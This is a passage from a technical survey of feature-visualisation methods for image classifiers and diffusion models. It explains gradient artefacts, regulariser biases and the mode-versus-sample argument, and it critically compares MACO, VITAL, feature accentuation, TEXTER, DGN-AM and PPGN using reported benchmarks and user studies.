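*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example. A two-by-two filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a 16 by 16 image in steps of two pixels, and the target is the sum of its outputs. The blocks do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient is 1 for three pixels in every block and −1 for the fourth, and this pattern repeats across the image like a checkerboard. If the filter moved one pixel at a time, every pixel away from the edges would be multiplied by each of the four weights once, so its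 gradient would be 2.

Gradient ascent adds this pattern to the same place in the image at every step, so it builds up. Random shifts move the image relative to the grid, which probably explains part of their benefit.

The effect is more extreme in some layers of ResNets, a widely used family of deep networks. These layers have filters that are one pixel wide and move in steps of two. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that such a filter skips three quarters of the positions in its input, so no gradient reaches them through that layer.

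Max-pooling has a similar effect. It keeps only the largest value in a block, so the whole gradient goes to one position and the others get zero, whereas average pooling would share the gradient equally. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference in a ResNet-50. The share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step, even in an untrained copy of the network, which suggests that the jump comes from the architecture rather than from anything the network learned. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the high frequencies.

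They computed these gradients on photographs to improve attribution maps, and did not optimise any images. They also used the gradient to predict how the network's output changes when the image changes slightly, and found that removing the gradient's high frequencies made the prediction only a little worse. The fine patterns in the gradient may therefore have little effect on how a network responds to ordinary photographs, even though optimisation can build them up until they have a large effect.

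The checkerboard isn't an error, though, because the gradient is exact. In the two-by-two example, brightening the pixels with slope 1 and darkening the others does raise the output. The gradient also can't be the only cause of unnatural images, since evolutionary algorithms found fooling images without using it.

### Deeper networks and vision transformers

The standard recipe suppresses fine patterns by scaling up the low frequencies. Fel and colleagues tested how well this works on a *vision transformer*, a network that cuts the image into square patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they optimised ten images to maximise the class logit. They then compared the average strength of each frequency in these images with that in the ImageNet training photographs. The optimised images had much more of their energy in high frequencies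 than the photographs did. They did not see this excess with the older networks LeNet and VGG.

They suggest that the scaling stops working when a model is too deep. The comparison doesn't establish this, because a vision transformer differs from VGG in much more than depth. Max-pooling is unlikely to be the cause here, since a standard vision transformer has none. But cutting the image into patches is equivalent to a strided convolution, so the first layer could still imprint a grid.

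Optimised images probably look unnatural partly because networks are sensitive to adversarial examples. Fel and colleagues note that the high-frequency patterns appear less often in networks trained to resist such examples. This training should make little difference if the patterns came only from the arithmetic of striding and pooling.

Results also vary between parts of a transformer. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that standard methods produce uninterpretable, adversarial-looking images for keys, queries and values. These are the fairly short lists of numbers that determine which patches a transformer combines and what it passes between them. However, images optimised for transformers had consistently better backgrounds than those optimised for convolutional networks.

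### Marks left by the regulariser

A regulariser can remove the static, but it also changes the parts of the image that the unit does respond to. Total variation, the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, is a good example because its effect on a linear unit has an exact formula. Suppose that the unit's weights contain two waves of equal strength, one repeating every 32 pixels and the other every 8. With a simple limit on contrast, the optimised image is a picture of the weights and shows both waves equally. With total variation (in the version with $\beta = 2$) as the only penalty, a wave that repeats every $P$ pixels and has strength $w$ in the weights appears in the image with strength

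$$\frac{w}{8\lambda \sin^2(\pi/P)}.$$

The broad wave is then about 15 times as strong as the fine one. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit responds to broad patterns and hardly at all to fine ones. A smaller $\lambda$ does not help, because it raises the contrast of both waves by the same factor. In a real network the effect is less regular.

Hand-written regularisers also leave the overall arrangement of the image unconstrained. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey that these regularisers match only the local statistics of photographs, such as smoothness and the colours of small patches. This helps to explain why images of class outputs contain scattered pieces, such as bits of shiny green pepper with no whole pepper. The network may have learned only the pieces, but it is also much easier to add another piece by changing individual pixels than to arrange the existing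 ones into one vegetable. The deletion experiments with fooling images give some support to the idea that the network learned only the pieces, because the extra copies raised the probability.

Extra terms in the objective can add content to an image as well as remove it. *Feature Visualization* used a term that rewards differences between several images of the same unit. The paper warns that this term can make unrelated things appear, such as eyes, so eyes in such an image are weak evidence that the unit responds to eyes.

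### The most probable image

Zhou and colleagues add a statistical explanation, which doesn't depend on the details of the network or its gradients. Consider the probability distribution

$$\pi(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(s(x) - \lambda R(x)\big),$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking the logarithm gives $s(x) - \lambda R(x) - \log Z$, which is the usual objective minus a constant. The optimised image is therefore the *mode* of $\pi$, the point where its density is highest. The regulariser acts as an image prior, under which an image has a density proportional to $\exp(-\lambda R(x))$.

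The mode can be very unlike a typical sample. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, but in practice about 60 of the tosses will be heads. Each sequence with 60 heads is less probable than the sequence of 100 heads, but there are so many sequences with 60 heads that together they are far more probable.

The effect grows with the number of dimensions. Zhou and colleagues demonstrate it with a standard Gaussian distribution, in which each of $d$ values is independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest at the centre, where all values are zero. But the squared length $\|x\|^2$ is a sum of $d$ terms that average 1 each, so the length of a typical sample is close to $\sqrt d$. To bound the probability of a much shorter sample, they use Markov's inequality, which gives for any $u > 0$

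$$P\big(\|x\|^2 \le \alpha^2 d\big) \;\le\; e^{u\alpha^2 d}\;\mathbb E\big[e^{-u\|x\|^2}\big] \;=\; e^{u\alpha^2 d}\,(1+2u)^{-d/2}.$$

Choosing $u = (1-\alpha^2)/(2\alpha^2)$ and simplifying leads to

$$P\big(\|x\| \le \alpha\sqrt d\big) \;\le\; \exp\Big(-\frac{(1-\alpha^2)^2}{4}\,d\Big), \qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

For a 224 by 224 colour image, $d = 150{,}528$ and a typical sample has a length of about 388. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the probability that a sample lies within half that length of the centre is at most $\exp(-21{,}168)$, which is less than $10^{-9{,}000}$.

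Zhou and colleagues show that an imperfect search has the same problem. If the optimiser usually stops within some distance of the mode, it still misses nearly all typical samples unless that distance is comparable to the typical length.

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues had already given a probabilistic reading of activation maximisation, in which the update is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta_1 \nabla_x \log p(c \mid x_t) + \eta_2 \nabla_x \log p(x_t) + \text{noise}.$$

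Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the network's probability for class $c$, and $p(x)$ is the image prior. With suitable step sizes and noise, this procedure approximately draws samples from the combined distribution. Without the noise, it is ordinary gradient ascent and climbs towards a mode. In the Gaussian case, the noise keeps $x$ at a length of about 388.

### How far the argument reaches

Photographs are not Gaussian. They contain objects, and their neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A sample from the standard Gaussian is pure static, and its mode is a flat grey image, so neither looks natural. The figure of $\exp(-21{,}168)$ therefore illustrates what can happen in many dimensions and does not describe photographs. Sampling from $\pi$ would also fail to make the images natural if the regulariser is a poor model of photographs.

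*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) provides evidence of a similar effect in more realistic distributions. It searched for images to which diffusion models assign a higher density than to their ordinary samples, and found blurry or cartoon-like pictures, even though the training data contained no cartoons. This supports Zhou and colleagues' general point, but these pictures have too little detail, whereas an image optimised without a regulariser has too much. The argument therefore explains why regularised images look smooth and empty better than it explains the static.

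An image can be typical in the technical sense without looking realistic. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) illustrates this with a fair coin, for which every sequence of a given length is equally probable. A run of only heads therefore counts as typical, though anyone would find it suspicious. *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019) similarly found that high and low densities learned from images did not readily correspond to typical and atypical pictures. Showing that an optimised image is atypical therefore does not explain why it looks odd to a person.

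More importantly, an atypical image can show exactly what a unit responds to, as the Gaussian case illustrates. Take a linear unit $s(x) = w\cdot x$ whose weights have length 10, and let $\lambda R(x) = \tfrac12\|x\|^2$. Then $\pi$ is a Gaussian centred on $w$, so its mode is a clean picture of the unit's weights. A typical sample is the same picture plus static of length about 388, which makes the pattern impossible to see. Samples activate the unit as strongly as the mode on average ($s = 100$), but the mode explains the unit far better, even though it is extremely atypical.

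Zhou and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer from the mismatch that such images are not interpretable. Their argument does establish that one image can be a poor guide to the range of images that activate a unit. Suppose the snout unit also responds to car fronts, and that $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ reaches 14 for the best image of noses and 13 for the best image of car fronts. The mode shows only noses, even if most of the probability under $\pi$ belongs to images of car fronts, because the mode depends on which image scores highest, not on how many score nearly as high. Drawing many samples would reveal the car fronts. Zhou and colleagues give this reason for replacing optimisation with EnergyDPS, a method that samples images from a diffusion model.

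## What do the newer methods MACO and VITAL change?

Unlike EnergyDPS, MACO and VITAL still optimise an image step by step. MACO, short for *magnitude constrained optimisation*, fixes how strongly each wave pattern appears in the image and optimises only the positions of the waves. VITAL optimises the image to produce internal activations like those of real photographs, rather than to maximise the activation.

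### Magnitude and phase

The older recipe freely adjusts one complex number for each wave in the image. Fel and colleagues, who introduced MACO, write it as

$$z = r\,e^{i\varphi},$$

where the magnitude $r$ is the strength of the wave and the phase $\varphi$ is its position, meaning where its light and dark bands fall.

Most of the visible structure in an image comes from how its waves line up. In a row of four pixels with the values (1, 0, 0, 0), only the first pixel is bright, and every wave has a magnitude of 1. Shifting only the finest wave by one pixel turns the row into (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The magnitudes are unchanged, but the single bright pixel is gone. Similarly, giving every wave in a photograph a random phase produces a cloudy texture without objects. Combining the phases of one photograph with the magnitudes of another usually gives a picture that people recognise as the first.

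Fel and colleagues cite five earlier works for the claim that people recognise objects by phase, not magnitude. The title of one of them asserts the opposite for quick judgements about scenes ("rapid scene categorization is an amplitude-based process"). Most of the five concern human vision, so they give a reason to expect images that people can recognise, but they don't show that a network relies on phase in the same way.

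### How MACO makes an image

MACO searches for the phases

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb E_\tau\Big[\,s\big(\tau(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\,|\mathcal F(x)|,$$

where $\mathcal D$ is a set of natural photographs and $\tau$ is a random transformation. In practice this works as follows:

1. Take the Fourier transform of many photographs, such as those in ImageNet, and average the magnitude of each wave. This gives $r$, which can then serve for every unit.
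2. Combine $r$ with the current phases and convert the result into pixels.
3. Add random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, cut out a random crop (a quarter of the image on average) and resize it.
4. Compute the activation and its gradient for the pixels, and from this the gradient for the phases.
5. Update the phases, leave $r$ alone and go back to step 2.

Fel and colleagues run 256 steps, a tenth as many as the older recipe. They adjust half as many values and don't have to choose a penalty weight $\lambda$.

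A linear unit shows what the constraint does. Write $|w_k|$ and $\theta_k$ for the magnitude and phase of wave $k$ in the unit's weights. Up to a constant factor, the activation is

$$s = \sum_k r_k\,|w_k|\cos(\varphi_k - \theta_k),$$

which is largest when $\varphi_k = \theta_k$ for every wave. The image then has the phases of the weights and the magnitudes of an average photograph. Fine patterns can't build up over many steps, because photographs contain little of them and $r_k$ never changes. Erhan and colleagues had fixed the total contrast of the image in 2009, and MACO fixes the contrast of each wave separately.

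MACO also produces a *transparency mask*. Step 4 already computes the gradient for every pixel, so the program averages these gradients over the whole run. Regions where the average is large stay visible and the rest fade out. The mask serves the same purpose as the clipping that Yosinski and colleagues used.

### What a fixed magnitude cannot guarantee

The constraint does not guarantee a natural image, since the cloudy texture with random phases satisfies it perfectly. Fel and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they write that it keeps the images in the space of natural images. The average spectrum also need not match any single photograph. A brick wall has far more fine detail than a cloudy sky, but MACO uses the same average spectrum for every unit.

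The constraint can also hide what a unit responds to. The linear unit from the earlier example has weights that contain two equally strong waves, one repeating every 32 pixels and the other every 8. MACO shows the broad wave about four times as strongly as the fine one, because magnitudes in photographs fall roughly in inverse proportion to frequency. This distortion is milder than the factor of 15 from total variation, but it leads a viewer to the same wrong conclusion. The image also contains waves that don't affect the unit. Their gradient is zero, so they keep their starting phases, and the mask can't remove them where they overlap with a pattern that does affect the unit.

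The constraint also doesn't rule out adversarial patterns. MACO allows each high-frequency component its natural strength, and the optimisation can align these components in whatever way most activates the unit. This is presumably why MACO still needs the noise and the crops.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some networks rely on spurious features, and that an image revealing such a feature may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

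### MACO against the older recipe

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the older recipe ("Fourier" in the tables) on two vision transformers (FlexiViT and ViT) and a ResNetV2. They optimised 500 images per network, each for the logit of a different ImageNet class, and used three measures. *Plausibility* is the distance from an image to photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. The *FID*, a widely used measure, is the distance between the set of optimised images and a set of real photographs, based on their features in a separate network. *Transferability* is the share of images that other classifiers assign to the intended class, averaged in the table over six classifiers.

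| Measure | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| | Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| Transferability (higher is better) | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| | Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

MACO scores better in every comparison, but its FID improves by only 2% to 8%, while its transferability roughly doubles on two of the networks. An image with high transferability contains things many classifiers associate with the class, and is not just a pattern that fools one network. High transferability is less clearly desirable in an explanation, because a researcher may want to see what is peculiar to one network.

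It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the fixed magnitude. In a further test on FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues removed the parts of MACO one after another. The scores are on a different scale from those above, even for the same network, so they can only be compared with each other. Full MACO had an FID of 211. Without the mask, the crops and the noise, which leaves only the fixed magnitude, the FID rose to 324.5. The older recipe scored 259 with its transformations and 312.5 without them. By this measure, the fixed magnitude alone did slightly worse than the older recipe without transformations, although it did slightly better on plausibility. The crops made the largest difference.

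In the same test, removing the crops and noise raised the unit's average logit from about 5 to 11.7, even though the resulting images looked less natural.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the images help people. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose the copy that would activate a unit more. One group saw no optimised images, and the others saw images from the older recipe, MACO or MACO with the mask. The analysis covers 174 people, who each answered 57 questions about class outputs of three networks.

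MACO images without the mask multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with seeing no images, and MACO images with the mask multiplied them by about 2. For example, someone who would be right 60% of the time without images would be right about 79% of the time with unmasked MACO images. Results with the older recipe did not differ significantly from those with no images. Adding the mask to MACO also made no significant difference.

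This is good evidence that MACO's images are more useful than the older ones for class outputs. But the result may not carry over to internal units, because all the units tested stood for nameable things such as broccoli or a cowboy boot, and a participant who recognised broccoli in the image already knew most of what the task required. The vision transformer was also significantly harder to predict than the other two networks, so MACO has not removed the difficulty with newer architectures.

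### How VITAL matches real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) criticises both MACO and the older method for producing repetitive patterns and irrelevant details. It attributes the problem to maximisation, because each extra nose in an image raises the snout unit's activation.

VITAL takes a set of reference images, usually 50, as input. For a class output, these are random photographs of the class. For an internal unit, they are the unit's dataset examples, which are the patches of training photographs that activate it most, with at most one patch per photograph.

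The program then runs the reference images through the network and records the distribution of activations in each channel. Suppose a channel that detects noses has activations of 4, 6, 3 and 5 at four positions in the generated image, each of which contains a nose. In the reference photographs, which show one nose each, the largest activation averages 6, the next 1 and the other two 0. VITAL pairs the values by rank, so the target is 6 for the 6, 1 for the 5, and 0 for both the 4 and the 3. The mean squared difference between the activations and their targets is 10.25, and reducing it weakens three of the four noses.

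Adding this up over several layers gives the quantity that VITAL minimises:

$$\mathcal L(x) = \sum_l \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{i=1}^{n_l}\big(z_{l,i}(x) - z^{\mathrm{ref}}_{l,i}\big)^2 + \alpha_{1} R_{\mathrm{TV}}(x) + \alpha_2\|x\|_2.$$

Here $z_{l,i}(x)$ is activation $i$ in layer $l$, $n_l$ is the number of activations in that layer and $z^{\mathrm{ref}}_{l,i}$ is the value paired with it. The last two terms are the familiar penalties on total variation and contrast. Each layer also has a weight (left out here), which Görgün and colleagues set by hand for each network. For example, the weight is 100 for the last block of DenseNet121 and 0.1 for the last block of the transformer ViT-L-32.

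Matching alone would copy everything the references have in common. Photographs of birds often contain grass, so an image for a beak unit would contain grass too. For internal units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its *relevance*, an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit. The estimate comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that starts at the unit and passes shares of its activation back through the layers. If a grass channel is very active but has almost no relevance to the beak unit, the product is small and the grass disappears from the image.

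The references also help with polysemantic units. Görgün and colleagues sorted 1,000 patches per unit into clusters and made one image per cluster. The images showed a burrito and the body of a dog for channel 485 of a ResNet50, and a mattress and a racing car for channel 909.

### What the reference images cost

MACO takes only one average spectrum from photographs and uses it for every unit. VITAL needs photographs chosen for each unit, which weakens the claim that an optimised image shows only what the network responds to.

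The problem is most serious for class outputs. VITAL normally leaves out relevance there, so the objective doesn't include the weights that turn the last layer's activity into a class score. An image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, comes from labelled photographs of agarics and from the network's general-purpose layers. When Görgün and colleagues included relevance, the image showed mainly the cap, which suggests that the network relies little on the stem. They describe this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the network's reasoning. Their main results for class outputs use the more interpretable version, which shows a whole mushroom although the network may use only part of it.

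When 20 photographs from other classes were added to the references, CLIP, which had no part in making the images, recognised the intended class in 47% of them instead of 67%. The explained network still classified 99.9% of the images correctly. The references can thus considerably change what is visible in an image without affecting whether it activates the right output.

### VITAL against MACO

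Görgün and colleagues made three images for each ImageNet class on five networks. They measured how often the explained network and CLIP each assigned an image to the intended class. The last column gives CLIP's accuracy on real photographs.

| Network | Own: Fourier | Own: MACO | Own: VITAL | CLIP: Fourier | CLIP: MACO | CLIP: VITAL | CLIP: photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
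| ConvNeXt | 60.1% | 66.1% | 100.0% | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5% | 9.2% | 99.9% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0% | 24.9% | 89.6% | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

VITAL leads MACO by a wide margin, and CLIP recognised VITAL's images nearly as often as photographs. But VITAL used 50 photographs of each class, while MACO had none. VITAL also has a better FID on every network (58.8 against 360.7 on ResNet50), but Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is close to what VITAL optimises.

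DeepInversion, an older method for class outputs, also uses feature statistics. ResNet50 itself recognised 100% of its images, but CLIP recognised only 29.9%. It had a better FID than VITAL (35.8). DeepInversion can't visualise internal units or handle vision transformers.

The scores for MACO are surprisingly low. ResNet50 recognised only 29.4% of the images that MACO had optimised for it, whereas Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of their MACO images for ResNetV2. The two papers used different networks and image sizes. Size clearly matters, since the figure for ResNet50 fell to 2.1% when the images were 1,024 pixels instead of 224. Another likely reason is that raising one logit doesn't keep the others down. One MACO image for "Maltese dog" got a probability of 0.41 for "silky terrier" and 0.20 for "coral reef". MACO can therefore be a strong or weak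 baseline depending on the settings.

The comparison also isolates MACO's central idea, the fixed magnitude, better than the original tests did, because here the Fourier baseline used the same crops and noise as MACO. Fixing the magnitude improved CLIP's recognition on all five networks but the FID on only two. It seems to help, though less than the original tests suggested.

Görgün and colleagues tested internal units by comparing generated images for 90 ResNet50 neurons with the 50 real images that activate each neuron most. Their score is the chance that a generated image activates the neuron more strongly than a real image from this set. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for Fourier and 0.26 for MACO. The Fourier and MACO images usually activated the neuron less than the real images did, even though these two methods maximise the activation and VITAL doesn't. Either the search was weak, or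 the crops, noise and fixed magnitude lowered the activation.

### VITAL's user studies

In the first of two studies, 58 people did three tasks. They rated how well an image of a class fitted its name, rated how well an image of an internal unit fitted photographs that activate it strongly, and described an image in their own words. Görgün and colleagues report that about ten times as many images from VITAL as from the other methods received one of the top two ratings in the first two tasks. For the third, they used a language model to measure how similar each description was to the true class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher, and its lowest-scoring 5% of images reached nearly 0.5, against 0.25 for the other methods.

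The second task favours VITAL because people compared its images with the same kind of photographs the images were optimised to match. The third is more convincing because nobody had been told what the image was meant to show. But it tests whether people recognise a class, and they would also recognise a good photograph of the class, even though it explains nothing about the network.

The second study, with 42 people, used the task with covered photographs and so comes closer to testing an explanation:

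| Units | Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 class outputs | 90.5% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 internal units | 87.3% | 88.9% | – | 95.2% |

The differences are small. The percentages for class outputs are consistent with 42 answers per method, which would mean people gave three more correct answers with VITAL than with MACO. Görgün and colleagues give no figure for people who saw no images, and this could matter a lot. In a pilot for the MACO study, people without images were right 83% of the time because the square often covered only background, so Fel and colleagues moved it.

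VITAL also fails on some classes. Its images of a vacuum cleaner and an ambulance are hard to interpret, and its images of a scorpion and a water snake for ViT-L-32 are unrecognisable. The matching compares which activations occur in a channel but not where, so poor images of objects with a complicated layout are unsurprising.

### Starting from a real image

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that begins with a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and exaggerates whatever the unit responds to in it. The objective is

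$$\max_x\ s(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\big\|f_l(\tau(x)) - f_l(\tau(x_0))\big\|,$$

where $f_l$ is the activity of an early layer and $\tau$ applies the same random transformation to both images. Measuring the distance in pixels instead led to faint patterns all over the background, because many tiny changes count for little in pixels even when they create edges that the network detects. The method uses the older Fourier recipe. MACO gave slightly noisier images with less contrast, and the paper's explanation is that fixing the magnitude constrains the search too much here.

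Feature accentuation addresses the narrower question of why a unit responds to one particular image. In one example, a network had classified a barber shop as a truck, and exaggerating the "truck" features in the image turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. But the method can also turn an iguana into a school bus, even though the network detects no bus features in the iguana. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds a mask that hides regions with little influence on the unit compared with regions in other images.

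In a test with about 300 people and 50 units of InceptionV1, participants chose which of two images would activate a unit. They were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with the unit's top dataset example and 58.4% with an accentuated image. The gain is modest, and the test used photographs chosen to be unlike the dataset example.

### Present uses

Optimised images now also serve as intermediate steps that no person needs to look at. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses MACO to explain a classifier's decision in words. Its system, TEXTER, finds the six neurons or SAE features that contributed most to a prediction and optimises one image to activate all of them. It then runs this image through the classifier, converts the resulting activity into CLIP's format and selects the closest of about 130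 candidate phrases. For a photograph of a cat, TEXTER returned "whisker spots", while an earlier method that used the whole photograph returned "cushions".

The choice of unit mattered a great deal for vision transformers. When Yamauchi and colleagues optimised images for the neurons of a ViT, the network assigned only 11% of the images to the class it had originally predicted, compared with 99% for SAE features. For a ResNet-50, neurons did slightly better than SAE features (92% against 83%). Some of the poor results that others have had with transformers may therefore come from explaining neurons rather than from the optimisation.

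The evidence for the phrases themselves is weaker. In the main comparison, Yamauchi and colleagues scored each method's phrases by their similarity to TEXTER's own optimised images, which favours TEXTER. Its lead was still small. For the ViT, TEXTER scored 0.228, against 0.219 for the earlier method and 0.213 for phrases picked at random.

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) apply optimisation to a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The diffusion model is the network under study, not a tool for making nicer pictures. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image called a *latent*, so they optimise the latent and decode it into pixels at the end. A feature can respond to different things at different steps of the noise removal, so they make separate pictures for up to three steps, those at which the feature is most often active. They start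 from an image that the model generated while they artificially increased the feature. Without this starting image, the optimisation produced only noise.

In a comparison of single channels and SAE features from the same layer, most pictures for channels were hard to interpret, even when the activation was far above normal. One channel reached 14.3, against a usual range of 3 to 5, with a picture that mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers. The pictures for SAE features were clearer, and included human figures, roses and cables. For feature 9984, the optimised pictures showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. Its dataset examples had no object or texture in common, and the diagonal they shared was easy to miss without first seeing the optimised pictures.

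Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged all of this by eye and chose their settings based on how the pictures looked. Each search began from an image made by the diffusion model, so parts of the result may come from that image. For the human-figure feature, one of the three steps produced plain pictures that resembled a human figure.

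## How do methods with a trained image generator work?

MACO and VITAL change the image directly, through its pixels or its waves. Most methods with a trained generator $G$ instead search for an input $u$ that maximises the activation $s(G(u))$. Depending on the method, $u$ is a list of numbers called a code, the noise from which a diffusion model starts, or a text prompt. Some recent methods nudge the image towards a higher activation while a diffusion model generates it, without searching for an input.

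### Searching for a code

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, introduced this approach before diffusion models were common. Their method, DGN-AM, uses a generator that roughly reverses an image classifier. The classifier CaffeNet turns a photograph into 4,096 numbers at its sixth layer, and the generator learned to rebuild the photograph from these numbers. Its training had three goals:

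- The rebuilt image should match the original photograph.
- It should produce similar activity in CaffeNet.
- A second network, which was learning to tell rebuilt images from real ones, should fail to do so.

The last goal makes the generator a kind of *generative adversarial network* (GAN), and without it the images are blurrier.

After training, the generator no longer needs a photograph, because it turns any list of 4,096 numbers into an image. DGN-AM therefore looks for the code

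$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\,[\,s(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|\,], \qquad \lambda = 0.005.$$

The method also clips each entry of the code to a range based on the values that real photographs produce. It therefore still uses regularisers, but applies them to the code instead of the image. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its image was.

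The gradient passes from the unit back to the pixels, as before, and then on through the generator to the code. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_y\, s(G(y)) = J(y)^{\top}\,\nabla_x s(x), \qquad x = G(y),$$

where $J(y)$ lists how strongly each pixel depends on each entry of the code. Take a toy generator that turns a single number $y$ into the four pixels $(y, y, 0, 0)$, and suppose the unit's slopes for these pixels are 3, 1, −6 and 6. Gradient ascent on the pixels would mostly create a sharp contrast between the last two. The slope for $y$ is $3 + 1 = 4$, so a search over the code brightens the first two pixels and leaves the others alone, because this generator cannot change them.

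A real generator can produce far more than this, but it sets the 154,587 values of a 227 by 227 pixel image from only 4,096 adjustable numbers. It can't produce most patterns of static, so they can't build up, however strongly they would activate the unit.

The choice of layer also matters. Nguyen and colleagues got highly repetitive fragments from generators that work from the codes of CaffeNet's convolutional layers. They suggest that this is because each number in such a code describes only a small patch, so the search fills in patches without information about the whole picture, such as how many robins it contains. In the sixth layer, by contrast, each number depends on the whole image.

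### Adding a prior on the code

DGN-AM produces little variety. From different random starts, its images for the class "cardoon" (a thistle-like plant) nearly always show a close-up of one plant against a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, tried to fix this by learning which codes are likely. Their method, PPGN, applies the noisy update rule from the survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune to the code $h$:

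$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1\big(R(h_t) - h_t\big) + \epsilon_2\,\nabla_h \log p(c \mid G(h_t)) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $R$ is a *denoising autoencoder*, a network trained to remove noise from its input. It is unrelated to the regulariser $R(x)$ of earlier sections. The term with $\epsilon_2$ raises the probability of class $c$, and the term with $\epsilon_1$ makes the code itself more likely.

It may not be obvious why removing noise makes something more likely. Suppose that clean values $x$ follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so the gradient of $\log p(x)$ is $-x$. If we add noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and then observe the value $x$, the best guess of the clean value is $R(x) = x/(1+\sigma^2)$. It follows that

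$$\frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2} = -\frac{x}{1+\sigma^2},$$

which approaches $-x$ as the noise gets smaller. The correction made by a good denoiser is therefore proportional to the gradient of the log density. The same holds for other distributions if the noise is small enough, so a network that has only learned to remove noise can serve as an image prior. Diffusion models rely on this relationship too.

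DGN-AM is a special case of the update with no added noise. Its penalty on the size of the code corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, which shrinks the code a little at each step.

To learn a better prior, Nguyen and colleagues first trained a denoiser on pixels, but it modelled photographs poorly and the search moved very slowly from one image to another. A separate denoiser for the codes gave results much like those of DGN-AM. They had more success when they made the generator part of the denoiser, so that $R(h) = E(G(h))$, where $E$ is the part of the classifier that turns an image into a code. This denoiser tends to turn an unrealistic code into the code of a realistic image.

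In the best version, $\epsilon_1$ was $10^{-5}$, $\epsilon_2$ was 1 and the noise was only $10^{-17}$. With so little noise, this is hardly random sampling, and the greater variety seems to come from the learned prior. Raising $\epsilon_1$ too far made the images generic.

To explain an internal neuron, PPGN uses the neuron's activation in place of the class probability. For one neuron that others had identified as a face detector, PPGN produced human faces, dog faces and a few things that barely looked like faces.

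Optimisation with a generator and a learned prior can still produce fooling images. When Nguyen and colleagues used captions as the target, some unrecognisable images got high scores.

### How a diffusion model generates an image

A diffusion model learns from photographs to which a program has added noise. If $x_0$ is a clean image and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, the noisy image at step $t$ is

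$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The network sees $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the noise. Write $\varepsilon_\theta$ for its prediction. Solving the equation for $x_0$ gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

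To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards through the steps. At each step, it predicts the noise, computes $\hat x_0$, moves the image part of the way towards it and, in the original version, adds a little fresh noise.

The early estimates are blurry because a very noisy image could have come from many photographs. They are also sensitive to errors in the predicted noise. An error of 0.1 at one pixel changes that pixel in $\hat x_0$ by about 0.17 when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, but by about 1 when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$.

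The predicted noise, multiplied by $-1/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, approximates the gradient of the log density of noisy images. This term has the same role as $R(h_t) - h_t$ in PPGN, except that a diffusion model covers many noise levels. The overall layout of the image forms at high noise levels, and the details appear as the noise decreases.

Stable Diffusion, which most of the methods below use, differs from this basic version in three ways:

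- It removes noise from a latent, which a decoder then turns into pixels.
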